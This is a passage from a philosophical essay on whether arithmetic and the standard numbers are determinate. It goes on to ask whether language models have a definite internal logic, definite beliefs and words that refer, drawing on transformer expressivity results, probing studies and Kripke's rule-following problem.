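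They compare this with vague words. Some theories of vagueness hold that there is definitely a smallest number of grains that makes a heap, but that no particular number is definitely the smallest. Similarly, it could be determinate that ρ is either true or false of the one number structure, but not determinate which.

They also point out that the agent proves the result for only one sentence at a time. It might try to cover all sentences by proving, within arithmetic, that second-order logic proves each of these results. But because of Löb's theorem, its theory doesn't in general let it infer that a sentence is true from the fact that second-order logic proves it.

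The objection about ρ is convincing against anyone who thinks proof alone gives arithmetic its meaning. It doesn't affect Field, who could say facts about time help explain which value ρ has.

### Could arithmetic be indeterminate?

A sceptic may accept all this and conclude that some sentences of arithmetic have no definite truth value. The sceptic could argue that "standard" has a meaning only relative to a background theory of sets. Every model of set theory has its own smallest model of arithmetic, which counts as standard there. But that model of set theory can be a set inside a second one, in which the first model's numbers form a nonstandard model of arithmetic. Joel David Hamkins has proposed that every universe of sets is related to some other universe in this way. With Victoria Gitman, he showed that if ZFC is consistent, there is a collection of models of ZFC in which this is true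 of every member. So the proposal is coherent, and it does not single out any universe as the one whose numbers are really standard.

Button and Walsh report two arguments that such a sceptic's position is unstable. The first, applied to numbers, is that if "finite", as we and the sceptic both use it, meant "finite according to model M", then M's nonstandard numbers would have finitely many predecessors in that shared sense. The sceptic could then not truthfully say that M contains infinitely large numbers. The second is that the sceptic's own theorems are about formulas and proofs, and so already rely on "finite".

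The sceptic can avoid both by not asserting any model theory. In Button and Smith's formulation, the sceptic points out that the opponent believes these theorems, and so must accept that PA has many models, and demands that the opponent explain how they refer to one in particular. Button and Smith consider this challenge well posed but very general. It has become the old question of how creatures like us can refer to any abstract object.

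The sceptical view still has consequences that are hard to accept. "PA proves φ" is a Σ1 sentence, as is "this program halts", so the sceptic has to allow that whether a theory is consistent may also be indefinite. The sceptic must hold that the PA searcher has definitely not halted by step 1, by step 2 and so on, but that there may be no fact about whether it ever halts. This makes sense only if "and so on" is indefinite, and most people find it easier to believe that they understand the phrase without being able to say how.

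Putnam ultimately rejected scepticism. He thought it a mistake to suppose that a language could have a complete use and still need an interpretation: "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." On this view, understanding a sentence means knowing what would verify it. Baldwin and Brîncuş, following Rudolf Carnap, argue similarly that one can pick out the numbers within set theory by constructing them, but that the question of how to pick them out has no content outside any such framework.

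This removes the puzzle about reference but leaves the one about truth. If a machine never halts and no acceptable reasoning could ever show it, nothing would verify the statement "it never halts". Putnam allows that some facts are "soft" and depend partly on our decisions. That is easier to accept for the axiom of choice, which he discusses, than for whether a machine halts.

Cheng separates the question of what fixes the meaning of "number" from the question of which extension of PA an agent has better reason to accept. An agent can be justified in believing Con(PA) even if nobody can answer the first question, and Cheng argues that PA + Con(PA) is better justified than PA + ¬Con(PA). But the justification becomes weaker for sentences that need stronger assumptions. Harvey Friedman found concrete sentences of arithmetic whose known proofs require large cardinals, which are infinite sets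 so big that ZFC can't prove they exist. In those cases, Cheng says, the choice between the sentence and its negation depends on whether we have reason to believe that large cardinals exist.

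## Whether a trained network has a definite internal logic

The arguments about what an agent means by "number" assume that it has a language, axioms and rules of inference. A programmer could find all of these in the code of McCarthy's advice taker, but a language model's code specifies only a long series of arithmetical operations. Training gradually adjusts the billions of numerical weights in those operations so that the model predicts text better, and nobody chooses any weight to express an axiom. "The agent's logic" can mean its language, its rules or its interpretation, so each of these needs separate evidence.

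### The language a model writes

Language models write first-order formulas, set theory or Lean on request, and can switch between them within one answer. Judged by its output alone, a model uses all of these languages, as well as ordinary English, which has no agreed formal logic.

Lean's kernel applies the same rules to a proof whether it came from a network, a person or a random search, so its acceptance of a network's proof does not show that the network itself uses those rules. However, a random search would almost never find a long correct proof, so a network that often writes them must have learned regularities that closely match Lean's rules. Many internal processes could produce that match, since even a person who thinks mostly in pictures can learn to write proofs that Lean accepts.

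A network would provide better evidence of an internal formal language if parts of its internal states corresponded to variables, predicates and quantifiers, and later steps combined those parts accordingly. Researchers can often read only much simpler information from a network. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from a network's internal state whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. These labels have no quantifiers, so they fit first-order and second-order logic equally well.

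### Logics that describe what transformers compute

Another line of research does match networks with particular logics. It studies transformers, the type of network used in most language models. Researchers ask which sets of strings a transformer can recognise, and look for a logic whose sentences define the same sets. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the numbers at each position using a weighted average of information from other positions.

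Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, used first-order logic with an extra quantifier that means "for at least half of the positions". This logic can define the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, using three conditions:

- At least half of the positions hold an a.
- At least half of the positions hold a b.
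- No b comes before an a.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every transformer that answers yes or no, there is a sentence of this logic that gives the same answer on every input. The theorem allows the precision of the network's arithmetic to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. It covers only this direction, and they believe that many sentences of the logic describe tests that no transformer can perform.

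*Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) relates transformers to a first-order logic that counts positions. The result assumes fixed precision, so if a network spreads its attention evenly over too many positions, each weight rounds to zero. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that with ordinary 16-bit numbers this happens only beyond about 100 million tokens.

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, studied fixed-precision transformers in which each position can attend only to earlier ones and receives no other information about its place. These networks recognise exactly the sets of strings definable in a temporal logic whose only temporal operator means "at some earlier position". To turn a formula into a network, Li and Cotterell give each part of the formula its own number in the internal state, which is 1 at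 positions where that part is true and 0 elsewhere.

"ψ was true at some earlier position" is hard to check when ψ has been true so often that the attention weights vanish. One layer can detect an earlier ψ while there have been only a few, so it can mark the second occurrence of ψ and perhaps a few more, but never more than a fixed number. The next layer looks for these marks. There are too few of them for its attention weights to vanish, so together the two layers give the right answer at every position.

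Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on a range of formal languages and tested them on longer strings. The networks scored 100% on every language that they can recognise according to the theory, and consistently made errors on the others. One of these other languages consists of strings of correctly matched brackets with a fixed limit on nesting depth.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) extends the translation to the inside of the network. Under similar assumptions, a first-order formula specifies exactly when each number in the internal state takes each of its possible values. This might seem to be the network's internal logic, but the matching logic depends on details of engineering:

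- Some models restrict part of their attention to a few preceding tokens, usually to save computation. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, proved that this adds a second operator, "at the previous position". With it a network can test whether a string ends in a, which it could not do before.
- If the arithmetic inside attention has unlimited precision, the matching logic is a temporal logic that counts. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reports that these networks also do more when they predict the next symbol than when they classify whole strings. With k layers they can classify strings made of up to k alternating blocks of a's and b's, but they can predict symbols correctly for up to k + 2 blocks.
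- *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) keeps fixed precision but exempts from rounding the quantities that grow or shrink with the length of the input, so that attention never vanishes.

*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), a survey, lists the main choices that distinguish these formal models: the type of attention, the position encoding, the precision and the use of written reasoning.

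None of these logics is a candidate for the logic of the network's beliefs. Their quantifiers range over positions in one finite input, so "for every i" covers perhaps a few thousand tokens, and nonstandard numbers cannot arise. The formulas also describe which function a network computes, regardless of its purpose. For any fixed input length, propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, can describe the circuits of a computer running Lean's kernel, even though the kernel checks proofs in a far richer logic.

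Merrill and Sabharwal's limit also applies only to a single pass through the network. Their proof does not hold once the tokens a network generates become part of its input, as when a model writes out its reasoning. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) cites a proof by Jorge Pérez and colleagues that transformers can in principle carry out any computation. Some transformer could therefore list the theorems of PA, of ZFC, or of any other theory whose axioms a machine can recognise. The proof does not show that training ever produces such a network.

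### Whether a network has definite beliefs

An agent's axioms are among its beliefs, so a network has definite axioms only if it has definite beliefs. In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for counting a network's internal state as a belief. Roughly, such states should be accurate about what the network has had the chance to learn, cohere with one another, work in the same way across different subjects, and affect what the network does. Interpretationists hold that, whatever its internal states, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its behaviour well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

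Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned the interpretationist test into an experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts about one uncertain fact. In three it estimated how likely the fact was, and in thirteen it made a decision that depended on the fact, such as whether to accept a bet.

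Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 answers about a case depended on a single number, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, one probability that the model stated directly had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were harder to predict, and often responded differently to bets and to instructions that should have led to the same choice.

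Passing this test does not require coherent probabilities. As *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out, a decision maker can really hold, and act on, beliefs that do not fully obey the probability axioms. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested coherence directly in seven recent models. In one type of problem, a model reads several sources' reports about a claim, together with the sources' track records. In separate conversations, it gives the probability that the claim is true, the probability that one source is careful, and the probability of the claim if that source is careful and if it is careless. The last three answers imply a probability for the claim, which should equal the first.

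The two figures differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from persistent incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal average gaps, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, while Gemini's persisted. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also had substantial persistent gaps. In every model, answers tended to be less accurate where the gaps were larger.

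Any agent that is a program must be somewhat incoherent, because no program can compute a coherent probability over PA. This limit doesn't explain the gaps on Potash's problems, since a short program can calculate the right answer to each one. The gaps are faults of particular networks, and they have nearly disappeared in the best networks.

Dies and colleagues used their probes to look for coherence inside 12 smaller models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They estimated each model's probability for a statement P by itself, and for P given another statement x that the model did not reject. The stability of a belief in P is the proportion of such statements x that keep the probability of P above the threshold for belief. Average stability was typically about 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The probabilities were usually close to coherent, but rarely exactly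 coherent. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones changed more when repeatedly challenged in 83% of the combinations of model and subject.

This last result is some evidence that the network meets Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition. A probe learns from statements that people have labelled, so it could pick up a pattern that the network never uses. The correlation with behaviour makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. To test whether the network uses the pattern, an experimenter would have to change the internal state and see whether the answers changed too.

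These experiments make it reasonable to attribute beliefs about particular facts to the strongest models, but it is harder to attribute a *theory* to them. Suppose a model says that the PA searcher never halts, and bets accordingly, however the question is worded. By the interpretationist test, it believes that the searcher never halts. But that belief follows from PA + Con(PA), from ZFC and from the usual second-order rules, and the model may also just be repeating what textbooks say. To tell these possibilities apart, one could ask about statements that only some of the theories prove. For example, ZFC and the second-order rules prove that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, but PA + Con(PA) does not. A model trained on mathematical writing will probably assert that too, and give an informal reason. Its answers may not fit any single list of axioms, just as most mathematicians' answers do not.

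### Following a rule for addition

Even if a network had definite rules, they would not determine what its sentences are about. Suppose a researcher found the part of a network that applies induction to a set variable. That part would work the same way under full and Henkin semantics, which differ only in which sets the variable ranges over. So neither the network's output nor a complete account of its workings could show that it uses full second-order logic.

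Saul Kripke raised a related problem in his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now answer that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant *quus*, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Everything you have done so far fits both functions. As *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes the problem, no fact about you seems to determine which function you meant.

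Barman and colleagues apply this to networks, whose training data is also a finite record of use. They trained a version of Llama with about a billion parameters to add numbers with up to 15 digits. It got 94% of such sums right, but only 0.1% with 16 or 17 digits. Extra training that made numerical structure more explicit raised accuracy at 16 or 17 digits to 27%, but accuracy at 18 or 19 digits was only 0.1%. After the extra training, probes of the network's internal state could recover the last digit of the sum 85% of the time, up from 13%. The network had better information about the sum but still had no procedure that worked at every length. Barman and colleagues also mention work by Yaniv Nikankin and others, who found that language models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics instead of one general algorithm.

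In another test, models received a rule for adding one digit at a time and had to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its written steps were all correct in only 24 of those cases. For 35-digit numbers, it got 39% of the sums right. The models tested are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the strongest of 2026. A model that can run a program also doesn't need to add long numbers itself. Still, the results show that a correct answer, even with written steps, is weak evidence that the network followed the stated rule.

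Making the network better at addition would not answer Kripke's sceptic. Suppose a network can handle a million tokens at once, with at most ten digits in each, so the longest decimal number it can read has ten million digits. Let N be 10 to the power of 100 million, and let a new version of quus agree with addition when both numbers are below N and give 5 otherwise. The two functions agree on every sum that the network could be given in decimal digits. If engineers ran the same weights on a longer input, the network would probably output neither the true sum nor 5.

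But the network can also write short general sentences, such as "x + 0 = x for every x". This is false of quus, since N quus 0 is 5. If the network accepts the sentence, the sceptic has to reinterpret "every" or some other word as well. The sceptic could, for example, swap N and N + 1 throughout, so that every name for N refers to N + 1 and vice versa. "Plus" then stands for an operation that takes N − 1 and 1 to N + 1. This reinterpretation is harmless, because the result is a copy of the standard model and every sentence of arithmetic keeps its truth value.

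Nonstandard models raise a different problem, because their "plus" agrees with addition on all the ordinary numbers, including those far above N. These models differ from the standard one only in having further numbers, which can change the truth value of a sentence such as "the PA searcher never halts". A larger context window would let people test more sums and so rule out some versions of quus, but it would not help rule out nonstandard numbers.

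One reply to Kripke is that a person who means addition is disposed to give the sum, even in cases that never come up. Barman and colleagues object that this raises the same question again, because we can ask what makes it a disposition to add rather than to quadd. The reply is weaker for networks than for people. We can blame a person's mistakes on tiredness or a lack of paper and say that the underlying disposition is correct. A network's weights specify its responses exactly, and for long enough numbers they may specify the wrong digits. We need a standard from outside the weights to call those digits errors.

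Kripke answers that a community supplies the standard by correcting its members. Barman and colleagues think this answer works better for people than for models, because a speaker takes part in a continuing practice, while a model under test faces only a fixed list of questions and answers. (*Machines of Meaning* reverses the order of explanation and derives the norms for using a word from its meaning.) The contrast is less sharp during training, because a laboratory that rewards a model for proofs that Lean accepts is correcting it by a general rule that covers proofs nobody has yet written. But Lean is itself a program with limited memory, and when it contains a bug, people decide what it should have done, so the standard still comes from people.

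### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Some philosophers and linguists deny that language models mean anything by their words. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe the main positions. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn what speakers intend to communicate, because it has no perceptual contact with the things they talk about. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that meaning consists in relations among concepts, and that models represent these relations. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that people can refer to Shakespeare without having met him, because they belong to a community whose use of the name leads back to him. For them, the issue is whether models belong to that community. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that reference requires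 a standard of correctness tied to the world, which models acquire mainly when people rate their answers during training.

Bender and Koller's objection is weaker for arithmetic than for cats or briefcases. Nobody perceives the number 27, so if people can refer to it, something other than perception makes this possible.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that every expression needs intentions or similar attitudes to give it a meaning. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, for example, the speaker's intention determines whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They also argue that language models have no attitudes of the right kind. On this view, a model's sentence "this program never halts" is neither true nor false until somebody interprets it, although readers can still gain knowledge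 from it.

Even if this is right, it may not mark a difference between models and people in how they refer to the standard numbers. An intention to talk about the standard numbers seems to face Putnam's question too, since something has to make it about those numbers and not a larger collection. Intentions can select one of two meanings that a community already distinguishes, as with "bat", but the sceptic doubts whether they can create the distinction between standard and nonstandard numbers.

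Lederman and Mahowald consider the view that language models are like libraries. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the original does, and a language model's text could inherit its reference from human writing in a similar way. They show that this can work even for sentences nobody has written before, provided that the model reliably carries over both the words and the structure that connects them. If so, the word "number" in a language model's text refers to the standard numbers if human mathematicians' use of it does, and is otherwise indefinite in the same way as theirs.

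The library view has trouble explaining new names for new things, because no human text has used the name for that thing. Lederman and Mahowald think that beliefs, desires and intentions would explain these cases more simply, so anyone who takes interpretationism seriously should count these cases as evidence that language models have such states. The difficulty seems smaller in mathematics, where a model usually defines a new name in familiar terms, and the name can get its reference from those terms. Interpretationism also doesn't settle whether a model's beliefs are about standard or nonstandard numbers, because beliefs about either would predict the same sentences and bets.

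### Which thing has the beliefs

It is also unclear whether a network's beliefs belong to its weights or to a single conversation, because one set of weights can run in thousands of conversations at once and its answers depend on the text in each. This difficulty hardly arises for the advice taker or for people.

Smolin and Wilder tested this by having two models reason about each case several times, then asking for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers from one conversation still helped to predict those from another, though usually less well than answers from the same conversation did.

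Longer interactions can have larger effects. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety before and after a ten-round debate with another model. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55% of cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet in 25%. Reading long political texts changed 27% of Grok 4's answers. Random variation probably does not explain all of these changes. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) repeated a set of judgements three times with different random seeds, and seven of eight models gave the same answer in at least 86% of comparisons between runs. However, the two studies used different models and questions, and mathematical beliefs may be harder to shift than political ones.

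If two conversations with the same model treated different sentences as axioms, the weights alone would not determine a single theory. A designer can avoid this by having another component decide which claims the system accepts. For example, if a system acts on a mathematical claim only after Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of it, the language and rules that govern what the system accepts are as definite as Lean's, whatever happens inside the network that proposes the proofs. The system's claims about numbers would still have unintended models, as all of Lean's theorems do.
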